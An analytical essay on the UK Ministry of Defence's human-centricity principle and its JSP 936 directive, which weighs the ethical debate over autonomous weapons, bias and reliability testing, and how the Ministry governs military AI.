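The assessment must also cover the system's whole life. If the army moves the drone to another region, the error rates may change. When it retires the drone, the footage and the trained model still exist, and someone must decide whether to keep them. The training cards mention that the long-term strain of using a system might eventually increase domestic violence in operators' families.

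In *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, Lee, Kenning and colleagues applied the principle to a drone project meant to help medics decide which battlefield casualties to treat first. Under human-centricity, the checklist requires that operators and casualties understand the AI's part in a decision and that medics can repeat the assessment. It also rules out a mode that would turn the drone into a lethal autonomous weapon.

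The checklist shows that a benefit and a harm can fall on the same people. The drone should help medics find and assess the wounded, but Lee and colleagues ask whether using it could expose its users to enemy action. They also ask whether it might become a source of intelligence, which could breach the Geneva Conventions. The project adds its own principles, including justice, under which medics should treat a badly wounded civilian before a less seriously wounded allied soldier. ATRACT can take this rule for ranking people by need from medical ethics, but human-centricity provides no such rule for the team assessing a target-recognition aid.

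An assessment is useful only if it changes something. Kainos, a software company that worked with Dstl on the Ministry's principles, held workshops on ethics and harm, partly because of the human-centricity principle. Participants considered misuse and the use of a system outside its intended setting, and the company says the results typically influenced how it tested the system. This is a supplier's account of its own work, but it describes a sensible next step. The drone team, for example, could test its concern about surrender with filmed examples.

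### No banned weapons, no threshold, no required human decision

The human-centricity principle does not ban any class of weapon. JSP 936 contains no list of acceptable or unacceptable systems, because the Ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. The Ministry accepts that some concepts might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that a team could make a given concept acceptable by changing its design or use.

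The drone example supports this view up to a point, since restricting filter mode removed a serious problem without the need to abandon the system. But a team that expects to find an acceptable version of every system may keep adjusting one it should abandon. Some functions may also be harmful however carefully developers build them. For example, software that infers from phone records who is a militant needs extensive surveillance.

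The principle also sets no numerical limit on false identifications, or on the civilian deaths that a given benefit could justify. The training cards leave these limits to professional judgement and argue that nobody can write computer code for "reasonableness". This argument has some merit, because the danger of an error depends on context. A false identification at sea with no civilian vessel within five miles is much less dangerous than one in a crowded street, so a single limit for both would be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

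Without any limit, however, a team can adjust its judgement to suit the system it wants. AutoNorms, a European research project, makes the broader criticism in work published by SIPRI (2025) that "broad and often ambiguous principles" do not sufficiently address the loss of human agency in decisions to use force. The Ministry could keep its flexibility and answer part of this criticism by requiring each team to set a limit for its own system before testing. The drone team, for example, might decide not to use the software near civilians if the error rate for any group exceeds a stated figure. It would have to justify any later change openly.

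Human-centricity also does not require a person to make or approve any particular decision. Requirements for human control come from the second principle, responsibility, and from the Ministry's policy on autonomous weapons. This control can range from approving each attack to setting limits in advance. A ship's defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles could do well under human-centricity if they save the crew and endanger nobody else, while a targeting program could do badly even if an officer approved every attack.

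### When the principle favours using AI

The principle also applies to decisions not to use AI. The 2022 policy says that there may be a strong ethical case for a system that is demonstrably beneficial or leads to a more ethical outcome, and that in some cases it might be unethical not to use AI. The foreword to JSP 936 gives reconnaissance and bomb disposal as examples of dangerous work in which AI could reduce the risk to people. If a robot can make a bomb safe as reliably as a soldier, sending the soldier needs a justification.

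This follows reasonably from taking benefits as seriously as harms. An assessment that compared AI with a world without mistakes would reject systems that could save lives. But until forces have used a system, its benefits are usually forecasts, and the people making them may want the project to succeed. The word "demonstrably" should therefore be taken seriously, and a manufacturer's average accuracy figure is not enough to satisfy it.

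The result can also depend on whether errors are compared per attack or per month. Suppose an army carries out 40 attacks a month without AI, and 10 per cent of them, or 4, hit the wrong people. A recognition aid reduces the error rate to 5 per cent. If the number of attacks stays the same, mistaken attacks fall to 2 a month. If the aid also lets the army carry out 120 attacks a month, mistaken attacks rise to 6, which is 50 per cent more than without AI, even though the error rate has halved.

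More attacks might end the war sooner and save lives overall, as the army could argue, but this is much harder to demonstrate than a lower error rate. JSP 936 does not say whether to compare individual attacks or whole campaigns. An assessment should report both comparisons, because people living in the area face the combined danger of all the attacks.

### Other meanings of "human-centred"

Human-centricity is about what happens to people, whereas human control is about who decides and whether they can change what a system does. The two overlap, since an operator who can stop an attack may prevent harm, and some developers combine them. ATRACT's checklist, for example, places meaningful human control under human-centricity. The training cards mostly treat them separately. Their index for the principle, *Human Centricity*, lists cards on stakeholders, diversity and military effectiveness,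 and the only title that mentions control is a case study about monitoring military divers.

User-centred design aims to make a system work well for the people who operate it. JSP 936 has separate requirements for what it calls human-centred design, under which developers must identify users' needs and involve users in development and testing. A footnote defines users broadly enough to include anyone the system affects. But developers can invite drone operators to a trial far more easily than civilians in an enemy-held town, so the operators' needs are likely to dominate. For example, a screen that lets an officer approve a target with one tap may suit the officer very well but endanger people on the ground.

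The Red Cross's "human-centred approach" to AI in armed conflict is closer to human control. It starts from people's legal and ethical responsibilities, and calls for them to keep control and judgement over tasks and decisions that could seriously affect human lives. If tests showed that an autonomous weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same attacks, that result would count strongly in its favour under human-centricity. The Red Cross's approach would still require asking whether the people using the weapon could make the judgements that the law demands of them.

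These differences make agreement between governments harder to interpret. CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI* lists maintaining "human centricity" among the points on which allies' views of military AI converge. Two allies could both accept the phrase while one assesses the effects on civilians and the other only makes sure an officer approves each attack.

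## Can an AI weapon treat the people it affects with respect?

Human-centricity calls for respect even for the enemy but also allows officials to weigh harm to some people against benefits to others, and the two can conflict. Suppose an army expects its soldiers at a group of checkpoints to kill ten innocent people by mistake over the next year, and expects armed robots in their place to kill six. Weighing the harms favours using the robots. An opponent might answer that no machine should ever decide to kill a person, even if using machines would save four lives.

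The UK Ministry of Defence nominally avoids the conflict by treating careful assessment as a form of respect. Many opponents of autonomous weapons use "respect" in a stronger sense, as a limit on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the overall benefit. The law of war already sets such limits. For example, soldiers may not kill a prisoner even if guarding him puts other lives at risk. The dispute is over whether a ban on killing by machine should be another.

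### The dignity argument

In outline, the argument against autonomous weapons runs as follows:

1. Deliberately killing a person, even a lawful target, is acceptable only if whoever makes the decision can grasp the value of that life.
2. An autonomous weapon makes the decision itself, because the people who activate it do not choose the particular person it attacks.
3. A machine cannot grasp the value of a life.
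4. Killing people with autonomous weapons is therefore wrong, however accurately the weapons select lawful targets.

The philosopher Asaro (2012) defends this conclusion on legal grounds in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He thinks the law of war presupposes human judgement because people have to interpret its rules in each case. For example, a civilian who takes a direct part in hostilities loses protection from attack. Under Red Cross guidance, deciding whether someone is doing so means judging whether the act is likely to cause enough harm, whether it would cause that harm in a single step, and whether it supports one side against the other.

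Asaro compares a decision to kill with a criminal trial. A defendant can question whether a rule fits the circumstances and appeal to another person's understanding, so Asaro thinks no computer should replace the judge, however well it performs. He argues that commanders may likewise delegate the use of force to subordinates, whom they must oversee, but not to a machine that cannot bear responsibility.

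Heyns (2017), formerly the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, adds that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to an object to destroy, without even a slim chance of appealing to an enemy's humanity. He compares programming one to passing a mandatory death penalty law, in which legislators decide in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. The comparison is imperfect, since a court judges an individual, while the law of war, as Heyns acknowledges, lets commanders attack people simply for belonging to the enemy's forces. Gunners who shell a trench, for example, do not assess each soldier in it individually.

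The argument also needs a reason to accept that a killer must grasp the value of a life. Lim (2019) points out in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow finds a possible reason in the work of Thomas Nagel, who held that people must treat one another as persons even in war. On this view, a soldier who checks whether someone is a civilian also acknowledges that this person may have a right not to be attacked, and nobody acknowledges this if a machine does the checking.

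### Bombs, mines and the wish to survive

Bombs and mines, like autonomous weapons, understand nothing. If an officer can respect the enemy while firing a missile, the officer can perhaps also do so while launching an autonomous weapon, and it is misleading to say that the weapon decides.

Sparrow accepts much of this reply. An officer who launches a cruise missile at distant coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. But he notes that the comparison could count against mines and missiles instead of in favour of robots. He adds that the more a weapon's supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is for them to call it a mere tool.

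The comparison makes it difficult to explain what is special about autonomous weapons. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* observes that opponents have struggled to agree on a property that all such weapons have, that no other weapons have and that always offends dignity. Haiden's essay *Non-conscious on conscious violence* (2025) offers one candidate by framing the problem as violence by something without consciousness against beings who have it, but mines also lack consciousness. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, the computer scientist Sharkey (2018) supports a ban but concludes that these weapons are not unique in offending dignity, and advises campaigners not to rely on the dignity argument alone.

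Sparrow defends the objection by comparing killer robots with the mutilation of corpses. Mutilating a corpse is wrong because it expresses contempt, even though the dead person feels no pain, and what counts as mutilation depends partly on custom. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that are allowed to kill, and argues that if most people see killing by robot as profoundly disrespectful, then it is. This explains how robots could be worse than missiles, but it also makes the objection depend on public opinion, which could soften as people get used to the weapons. Some people may also oppose the weapons mainly because they expect mistakes, and better performance might change their minds.

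Another reply is that the victim dies either way. A stronger version rests on what people under attack would choose. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to the more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Those drones had remote pilots, but civilians might prefer accurate robots to frightened soldiers for the same reason. Sparrow answers that people forced to choose between two threats to their lives have not freely consented to either. He is right that their preference does not justify the attack. But if an army will fight there anyway, it can hardly claim to respect the residents while ignoring which method they would rather face.

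*Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* raises the similar question of whether a precise weapon that kills at once might offend dignity less than an imprecise one. Imprecise weapons have often left the wounded to die slowly and without medical care.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "dignity". Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, describes it as an open concept that lets even fierce adversaries express agreement. According to Sharkey, Birnbacher prefers to tie it to a short list of individual rights, including rights against severe humiliation and against being treated merely as a means to other people's ends. He does not think that being killed by a machine is humiliating in itself. But he accepts that both unpredictable weapons and remotely controlled drones over a town could cause civilians such intense dread that living under them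 violates their dignity.

On Birnbacher's account, an assessment team could investigate a threat to dignity by finding out how people live under a weapon. His account offers less to soldiers. He says they know what war involves and may be able to opt out, but many conscripts can't.

The replies to the dignity argument are strongest against its claim that the machine, rather than the officer, makes the decision. They don't settle whether the officer's decision shows enough respect if the officer knows only the area and the type of target. That depends on how much the officer leaves to the machine, so the argument is better for ranking weapons than for dividing them into two classes.

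### Arkin's case for machines without fear or revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. As Sparrow summarises the case, robots could carry better sensors, combine information from many sources quickly and take greater risks to confirm a target. They would not act out of fear or anger. Arkin has also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any action the law forbids.

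Heyns gives an example that supports Arkin. A soldier meets a stranger who may be a fighter, and shoots to be safe. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. The law requires soldiers to presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt, and a machine with no life to lose could follow this rule more easily. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns also noted that robots do not rape, and would not torture civilians unless someone programmed them to.

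Critics reply that Arkin underestimates how much judgement the rules require. Sparrow points out that a man may carry a rifle because local custom links weapons with male honour, and that a badly wounded soldier can look like one lying in ambush. Writing in 2016, he doubted that any computer short of human-level intelligence could handle such cases. Language models can now discuss them fluently, so his forecast needs to be tested again. But a good answer about a written example is weak evidence of what a weapon would do with a blurred picture from its camera.

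Some of the benefits Arkin describes do not require an autonomous weapon. Asaro observes that operators who control a weapon from a safe distance already escape much of the fear that leads to mistakes. If software became better than people at recognising civilians, it could advise those operators, who would still make the decision. The case for letting the machine decide is therefore strongest when advice would come too late, when the enemy has cut the radio link, or when operators would act on anger even from a safe distance.

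Removing emotion from decisions to kill also removes mercy. Heyns's UN report warns that machines built to meet the law's minimum standards could never rise above them, whereas soldiers sometimes show compassion. A fair comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons would therefore have to count the people whom soldiers spared but could lawfully have killed, as well as those they killed in anger. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint.

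### A fair comparison with soldiers

Arkin compares robots with real soldiers rather than perfect ones. Sparrow objects that if an army deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters, it cannot excuse this by pointing out that others kill three. Heyns thinks perfection is too much to ask, but he would examine machines more closely than the average soldier, much as people expect more skill from a medical specialist than from a general practitioner.

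Whatever the standard, the comparison must cover similar situations. Suppose soldiers wrongly open fire in 1 per cent of encounters in open country and 5 per cent in towns, while robots do so in 2 per cent and 8 per cent. The robots are worse in both places, but if 80 per cent of the soldiers' encounters take place in towns and only 10 per cent of the robots' do, the soldiers' overall error rate is 4.2 per cent and the robots' is 2.6 per cent. An army that published only the overall figures would make the robots look less error-prone than the soldiers.

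Mistakes that many copies of a machine share can also distort the comparison. Suppose 500 checkpoint robots replace soldiers who wrongly shoot someone in 1 of every 1,000 encounters. Each robot has ten encounters a day, so together they have 5,000, in which the soldiers would have made about five mistakes. The robots make none except on one day in 200, when a dust haze causes them to mistake walking sticks for rifles. On that day they wrongly shoot someone in a tenth of their encounters, or 500 times. Their long-run average is 2.5 mistakes a day, half that of the soldiers.

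If each day's weather is independent, a 100-day trial has about a 61 per cent chance of including no hazy days (0.995¹⁰⁰). In that case, the robots would make no errors in 500,000 encounters. Testers who treated these encounters as independent would calculate an upper bound on the error rate of about 1 in 167,000, although the true average is 1 in 2,000.

Soldiers' mistakes can also come in clusters, for instance after bad intelligence or the death of a friend. But identical robots have the advantage that engineers who find the fault can correct all 500 at once. An army would need to know both the average number of mistakes and how many are likely on the worst day.

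Even if AI weapons reduce mistakes, they may not save lives if governments use force more often. Heyns argues in his UN Human Rights Council report that people hesitate to go to war because they fear dying, losing loved ones and having to kill. Robots weaken all three restraints on the side that owns them. If the public would not have supported sending troops, the alternative to sending robots may be no attack at all. Total deaths could therefore rise even if each conflict killed fewer people.

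Critics of this argument say it would also count against precision bombs and anything else that protects soldiers. Heyns answers that reducing soldiers' risk is different from removing it, because a side that risks nobody is no longer really taking part in a war. Sparrow accepts the concern but notes that it also applies to remotely piloted weapons. The concern therefore gives a government little reason to prefer a remotely piloted drone to an autonomous one. It is still a good reason to be cautious about a mission on which the government would never have sent soldiers.

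### Who answers for a wrongful death?

A court can punish a soldier who murders a civilian, but if an autonomous weapon kills a civilian whom nobody meant to attack, there may be nobody it would be fair to punish. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow raised the problem in the 2007 paper *Killer Robots*. Heyns cites that paper in his UN report, where he concludes that a weapon would be unethical and unlawful if its nature made it impossible to hold anyone responsible for its effects.

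The report considers who might be held responsible for the death. Punishing the robot would be pointless. Programmers and manufacturers each contribute only a part, and perhaps none of them understands how the parts interact. Victims could sue the manufacturer, but they would usually have to sue in a foreign country and often couldn't afford to. Commanders are liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to act, but a commander may not understand the software well enough to foresee what it will do.

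The main reply is that the weapon is a tool rather than a subordinate. Commanders answer directly for their decision to use it, as they do for artillery, and courts don't have to treat the machine as having planned a crime. Sparrow later conceded much of this, writing that the responsibility argument probably relies on a more demanding idea of autonomy than many real weapons meet, and that at least some of those in development seemed likely to have no agency of their own. If so, they carry out the intentions of the people who command their use.

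Asaro places part of the responsibility on designers. He considers it unethical to intentionally design a system that leaves nobody responsible, or one that forces its operators to decide without enough time or information. The UN Human Rights Council report suggests naming the responsible people before a weapon is used, recording every lethal attack, reviewing all the footage and relying more on state responsibility. Heyns warns that if responsibility is spread too widely, in effect nobody is responsible.

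These measures can establish who must explain a death, compensate the family and correct the fault, but they don't guarantee that anyone deserves blame. Suppose a commander uses a well-tested weapon within its limits, and a flaw that no one could reasonably have found kills a family. Perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be when a carefully made shell has a hidden defect. The gap is more troubling when the army knew that nobody could predict the weapon well and used it anyway, but then the people who approved it are at fault. The gap is therefore a strong argument against unpredictable weapons and vague chains of command, but a weaker one against every autonomous weapon.

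### A missile-defence gun, a decision aid and a weapon that hunts people

The easiest case is the American Phalanx, a gun that automatically detects, tracks and shoots at missiles approaching a ship. A missile has nobody inside, so shooting it down raises no question of dignity. The gun's speed may save the crew, and the captain who switches it on can answer for that decision. Asaro, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, thinks a treaty might exempt borderline cases such as defences against ballistic missiles.

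Phalanx can also shoot at aircraft with people on board. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) argues that it is much easier to imagine an autonomous weapon staying within legal and ethical limits when it defends a ship against enemy aircraft than when it targets individuals in a crowded city. This answers the worry about mistakes but not the dignity argument, because a pilot is as much a person as a soldier in the street. Someone who accepts the weapon in this case must think either that self-defence in an emergency justifies it or that the captain's decision to switch it on is enough human judgement.

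A decision-support system for targeting can satisfy the dignity argument because a person still decides. Asaro recommends using software this way if it becomes better than people at recognising civilians. But he insists that the person have training, information and time to think, and be accountable. Someone who only approves names from a list may be "no better than an automaton". If officers spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, as one of them reported, their approval would not meet his standard.

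Arkin's argument also supports using AI to give officers good advice, but an officer can still be frightened or angry, and may reject a correct warning, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did. Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person, because the officer who pressed the button is easy to identify, even if the people who set the pace of work left no time for a proper check.

The positions differ most over weapons that find and attack people without human approval, such as a drone that searches a town for armed men. Asaro, Heyns and Sparrow would reject such a drone even if it made fewer mistakes than soldiers. Under Arkin's argument, it would be acceptable if it performed better than soldiers in the same streets, which nobody has yet shown. The commander would be responsible for choosing the town and the target profile, but would have made no judgement about the individual people the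 drone killed.

The weapon's opponents disagree about whether restricting where it operates gives humans enough control. The UN report describes South Korean sentry robots that detected people with infrared sensors in the demilitarised zone along the border with North Korea. At the time of the report in 2013, humans controlled the robots, which also had an automatic mode. If an officer switched on that mode in a strip of land that no civilian can enter, Heyns would say the officer had already distinguished fighters from civilians by choosing that place, and so exercised some human control. He requires deliberation somewhere in the process, though not necessarily before every shot. Asaro would still object, because he requires a considered human decision for each use of force. The sentry must also recognise a deserter who walks across to surrender, and keeping civilians out does not make that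 easier.

### Disagreements that test results cannot settle

Almost everyone in this debate could accept a gun that shoots down missiles, or AI advice that an officer has time to question. They also agree that weapons that cannot reliably recognise civilians should not target people in towns. Better tests would help with all these judgements, and could show whether Arkin's prediction about accuracy is right.

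But suppose the tests are excellent, and the checkpoint robots would certainly kill six innocent people a year where soldiers would kill ten. Soldiers who receive the robots' advice but make the final decision would kill seven. Insisting on a human decision would then mean one more death a year than leaving it to the robots, or four more if an enemy jammed the link and soldiers had to decide without advice. Tests can measure this difference, but they cannot show whether an army ought to accept it. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths will choose the robots. Heyns denies that restrictions on force are "simply a numbers game", but anyone who agrees with him has to be able to defend the extra deaths to the victims' families.

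Surveys have a similar limit. They can show how many people think killing by robot is disrespectful, but not whether an army should give up a more accurate weapon because of that opinion.

Error rates are least useful for judging whether a weapon treats enemy soldiers with respect. Testers count the killing of a lawful target as a success, so even a perfect score cannot show whether the killing wronged that person. Officials who apply the British principle to a weapon that selects people to kill must therefore decide for themselves what respect they owe enemy soldiers beyond obeying the law.

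## How does the British Ministry of Defence apply its principles?

The British principles leave officials to judge what respect requires and how much harm is acceptable. A directive, JSP 936, sets out which officials make those judgements and what evidence they need. The UK Ministry of Defence applies it to target recognition, planning aids and language models in personnel software, from a system's first idea to its disposal. The ministry exempts a few everyday tools, such as public search engines and office assistants whose output carries little risk.

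### Risk ratings and approval

Suppose the Army wants cameras at the gate of an overseas base to alert guards to visitors who may be carrying weapons. A guard who receives an alert might search the visitor or, at worst, shoot. The project team must begin with an ethical risk assessment that covers the five principles and the harm the system could do. It must also consider whether AI is the right tool. Because AI can be unpredictable and opaque, the Ministry wants teams to compare it with existing technology, such as a metal detector. In some applications, nobody will be able to show that the software is dependable enough, and the team must then do without AI.

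The team then rates the project's overall risk by combining the impact of possible harm with its likelihood. The rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Level of approval |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers by exception |
| Major | Defence-level oversight, for example by the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
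| Moderate or minor | Oversight within the organisation running the project, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |

The Second Permanent Secretary is one of the Ministry's most senior civil servants. The approval level depends on ethical risk, so a project can reach ministers even if it is too cheap to do so on cost alone.

The rating is based on residual risk, which is the risk that remains if all safeguards are in place and work as intended. Suppose the cameras wrongly flag 100 visitors a month, and the safeguard is a guard who looks carefully at each person before acting. If the team assumes that guards will recognise 98 of these alerts as false, it will expect 2 visitors a month to face an armed search for no reason. If it assumes they will recognise only 80, it will expect 20. The first estimate might lead to a moderate rating and approval within the Army, while the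 second might send the project to a Defence-level committee.

Counting safeguards makes sense, because almost any weapon would be rated critical without them. But the team that wants approval also estimates how well its safeguards will work, and an optimistic estimate lowers both the risk rating and the seniority of the people who examine it. The experiments on automation bias give approvers good reason to doubt any estimate that relies on human checking. They could ask for a trial with planted false alerts before they accept the rating.

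The Ministry gives special attention to AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and to novel or contentious uses. Paragraph 90 requires teams to refer projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the Ministry's AI policy team, but it is unclear whether they must refer every such project or only those whose ethical risk calls for top-level ownership. On the second reading, the policy team might never see a targeting aid with a moderate residual risk rating.

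### The rules on bias

Paragraphs 66 to 71 start from the view that unintended bias is common in AI and can harm people even when a human makes the final decision. Teams must analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias. If harm may result, they must develop ways to monitor and reduce it. When a bias is intentional, they must still consider the harm it does and reduce it "as appropriate". Defence organisations must also create a culture in which people of any rank feel safe to raise problems. This matters because junior personnel may notice a problem before analysts do.

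The directive also says that training data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Balance can mean including more examples of something rare than a representative sample would contain, so that the model learns to recognise it.

Suppose 8,200 unarmed visitors pass the gate in a month, and 200 of them use a walking stick or crutches. The cameras mistake some of the sticks for rifles. They flag 10 per cent of the people with sticks or crutches (20 visitors) and 1 per cent of everyone else (80 visitors). The analysis that JSP 936 requires should uncover this difference, even though the overall rate is only 1.2 per cent. The team could then retrain the software with more pictures of sticks and crutches, or warn guards to expect these false alerts.

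JSP 936 does not specify how large a gap is acceptable or which measure of fairness to use. The measures can conflict and no single one would suit every system, so the Ministry can reasonably leave that choice to the team. The absence of any duty to calculate separate error rates is harder to defend, because a team that never broke down its results by traits such as age, sex, race and disability could still claim to have analysed its data and model for bias. The directive mentions discrimination against "protected characteristics", British equality law's term for such traits, which gives a team a starting list.

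### The rules on reliability

According to paragraph 73, reliability "does not mean that outputs are entirely predictable". A system is reliable if its behaviour meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria. Nobody can predict which visitor will trigger the next alert at the gate, but the team can set limits on the share of unarmed visitors the cameras flag and the share of weapons they miss, then test whether the cameras stay within them. In Holland Michel's terms, the Ministry demands technical predictability and accepts that operational predictability may be low.

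This standard is workable for software that no one can fully explain, but like the comparison with artillery, it depends on tests under conditions similar to those of use.

The Ministry tries to deal with this by adding robustness, the ability to respond suitably to inputs the designers did not plan for. It accepts that no one can list all such inputs in advance, and that a system may make errors even within its operational design domain. Paragraphs 72 to 82 therefore require several things of the team:

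- Define the operating context and explain it to operators and to the people who own the risk.
- Limit the system's behaviour, for instance by area, time or function.
- Set performance targets, and show that the system meets them with a degree of confidence that matches the danger of failure.
- Define and demonstrate a suitable response to inputs that are outside the design but reasonably likely.
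- Analyse security threats and likely failures, including failures that could spread between connected systems.

When AI replaces an existing method, the team must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, it may be enough to show that the new system is "globally at least equivalent", meaning that it does at least as well overall.

An overall comparison can hide a bias. Suppose guards without cameras wrongly single out 3 per cent of all unarmed visitors, which is 246 of the 8,200. The cameras single out 100, a large improvement. But they single out 20 of the 200 people with sticks, while the guards single out 6, so the cameras are more than three times as bad for this group. The Ministry warns teams against treating its principles in isolation. Here, a team that checked only reliability would approve a system that it would have sent back if it had also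 analysed bias.

### Testing, monitoring and withdrawal

The team must keep separate data for training the model, for testing progress during development, and for a different team to verify the finished model. Tests must cover the whole operational design domain, including its edges, and show that the system behaves safely when it leaves that domain. For the gate cameras, that would mean testing at dusk, in dust and with market-day crowds. If the Army buys a product made for shopping centres, it must find out how a military gate differs and how much worse the software performs there.

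Once the cameras are in use, the Army must monitor their performance and surroundings at an "appropriate" rate. If false alerts triple at harvest time because farmers arrive with long tools, a weekly count will show the increase quickly, but a yearly review may not show it until the season is over. For important or risky decisions, an expert should also check the software's output.

Guards at a gate can easily count false alerts, because a search shows whether the visitor was armed. Missed weapons are much harder to count, because guards have no reason to search people the cameras did not flag and would have to search a random sample of them. With a targeting system, both kinds of error are hard to count, because an army often cannot establish afterwards whether a person it attacked or ignored was a fighter.

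If the supplier retrains the software, the team must test old abilities as well as new ones, in case retraining has weakened the old ones. A material change in the project's scope or outputs requires a new ethical risk assessment, and the new rating may need more senior approval. If the Army moves the cameras to another base, it must check again how people will control them and who is accountable.

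Paragraph 91 contains the directive's strongest safeguard. The Ministry must safely halt development or use if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is happening or the risk is catastrophic. It must also withdraw a system whose behaviour goes outside acceptable bounds until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. The paragraph does not name the person who gives the order, which could cause delay, especially if a commander has come to depend on the system. British police chiefs faced much weaker pressure when forces complained about losing leads, and they reversed their correction within about a month.

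### How much the directive leaves to judgement

JSP 936 only recommends some important safeguards. Projects with significant ethical risk "should" have at least an ethics manager and an independent means of checking ethics, so such a project can lack both without automatically breaching JSP 936. Many compulsory duties also depend on words such as "appropriate", "reasonable" and "commensurate". For instance, a team must monitor its system but largely decides how much monitoring is enough.

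Teams may also tailor the directive when a requirement is impossible to meet for a particular kind of AI. They must assess and manage the extra risk, but the paragraphs on tailoring do not name anyone who must approve the exception. Older systems are expected to comply only as far as possible. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Organisations that could not yet comply were to understand the risk and plan how to comply.

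Flexibility is useful in a directive that covers both personnel software and weapons, because a single set of strict rules would make a leave-booking assistant far too expensive, while a looser set would be dangerous when applied to a missile. The Ministry could have kept this flexibility and still made some duties mandatory by risk level, for example by requiring independent checks for anything rated major or above.

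The directive is also inconsistent about when project owners must inform their organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer. It requires them to do so for systems of "medium or high" risk, but the five ratings include neither term.

### The October 2025 report

A Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) oversees an organisation's compliance with the Ministry's AI policy. Each organisation's executive board must give the Second Permanent Secretary a yearly statement of AI ethical assurance, supported by evidence that an auditor could check. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the findings of these statements. By then, 17 organisations had a RAISO, including the Army, the Royal Navy and the Oil and Pipeline Agency.

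The report assesses how well prepared organisations are, including their leadership, training, staffing and risk procedures. It does not assess individual systems, and RAISOs do not test or certify them. An organisation could therefore have a capable RAISO, a complete list of its AI projects and a clear way to raise concerns, and still use cameras that flag people with walking sticks ten times as often as everyone else.

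Its overall verdict is that responsible AI in the Ministry is "at a formative stage". Most organisations had a good understanding of where they used AI, and over half had introduced ethics guidance and training. A minority said they were not yet using AI, which may explain why some of the others had not. The Ministry also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. That conclusion relies on organisations' self-reports, and the public version gives no figures to check it against.

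Every statement mentioned the shortage of qualified and experienced staff, which the report calls the most significant challenge. The shortage affects JSP 936 more than it would a stricter set of rules, because the directive relies on expert judgement at nearly every step. Experts have to decide whether a bias is unwanted, how much testing is enough and how often to monitor. In some organisations, experts support the RAISO alongside their main jobs.

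When its own staff lack the necessary skills, the Ministry must bring in outside help, which may also be in short supply. According to a briefing paper from Imperial College London, a range of factors limit both the supply of and the demand for AI assurance, the work of gathering evidence that a system can be trusted.

Contracts with suppliers present a further difficulty. Organisations told the Ministry that they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) argues that recent reforms have made procurement faster without necessarily addressing what is unusual about AI, and recommends redesigning contracts. Under JSP 936, teams must analyse data for bias, but they only "should" consider access to the supplier's data and algorithms when writing a contract. A team that signs without securing access may later be unable to do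 the required analysis.

The report does not name any AI system that passed or failed an assessment. It also does not state how many systems received each rating, how many teams used tailoring or whether anyone halted a project. Its closing summary urges the Ministry to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published text does not list them.

The Ministry appears to have published neither a second report nor a new version of JSP 936 by mid-November 2026. It had promised to review the directive at least every two years, and the current version dates from November 2024, but a review need not produce a new edition. Organisations must still provide their yearly statements whether or not the Ministry publishes a summary.

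### The advisory panel and the policy refresh

The Ministry of Defence says that the AI Ethics Advisory Panel, which helped with the 2022 principles, meets several times a year. The panel held its tenth meeting in February 2025 and its eleventh in December 2025. Members asked for more frequent meetings, and the officials who support the panel agreed to draw up a schedule.

At the February meeting on AI agents, Nick Colosimo of BAE Systems warned that unbounded agency would create unbounded risk, according to minutes published by the UK Ministry of Defence. He recommended independent safeguards, formal limits set by operators and checks while the system runs. He thought engineers could adapt existing techniques to physical machines such as swarms of drones, but might find this harder in cyber operations. Others pointed out that each additional agent adds places where something can fail.

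Panel members also said that existing benchmarks for comparing human and AI performance were not yet effective, and that defence needed its own tests for people and machines working together. This is a serious problem for the reliability rules in JSP 936, which require teams to demonstrate performance and sometimes to show that AI does at least as well as the people it replaces.

Officials planned to present an analysis of the assurance statements at the next meeting. The December minutes do not record one, but the October report had already covered the same subject publicly.

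In December, the head of the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit told the panel that the Ministry needed to refresh its approach to AI. He mentioned the changes since 2022, including the arrival of ChatGPT, and said a new document could reaffirm the ethical principles and strengthen the policy. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, panel members wanted the document to cover agents and cyber security, and to discuss the ethical risks of not using AI. They also suggested case studies showing how teams had handled trade-offs between principles and who had made the decisions.

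Such case studies would be useful because JSP 936 says teams will almost always have to balance the principles against each other, and that good practice will differ from case to case. Without worked examples, a team has little to guide it when, for example, better reliability requires more surveillance of local people.

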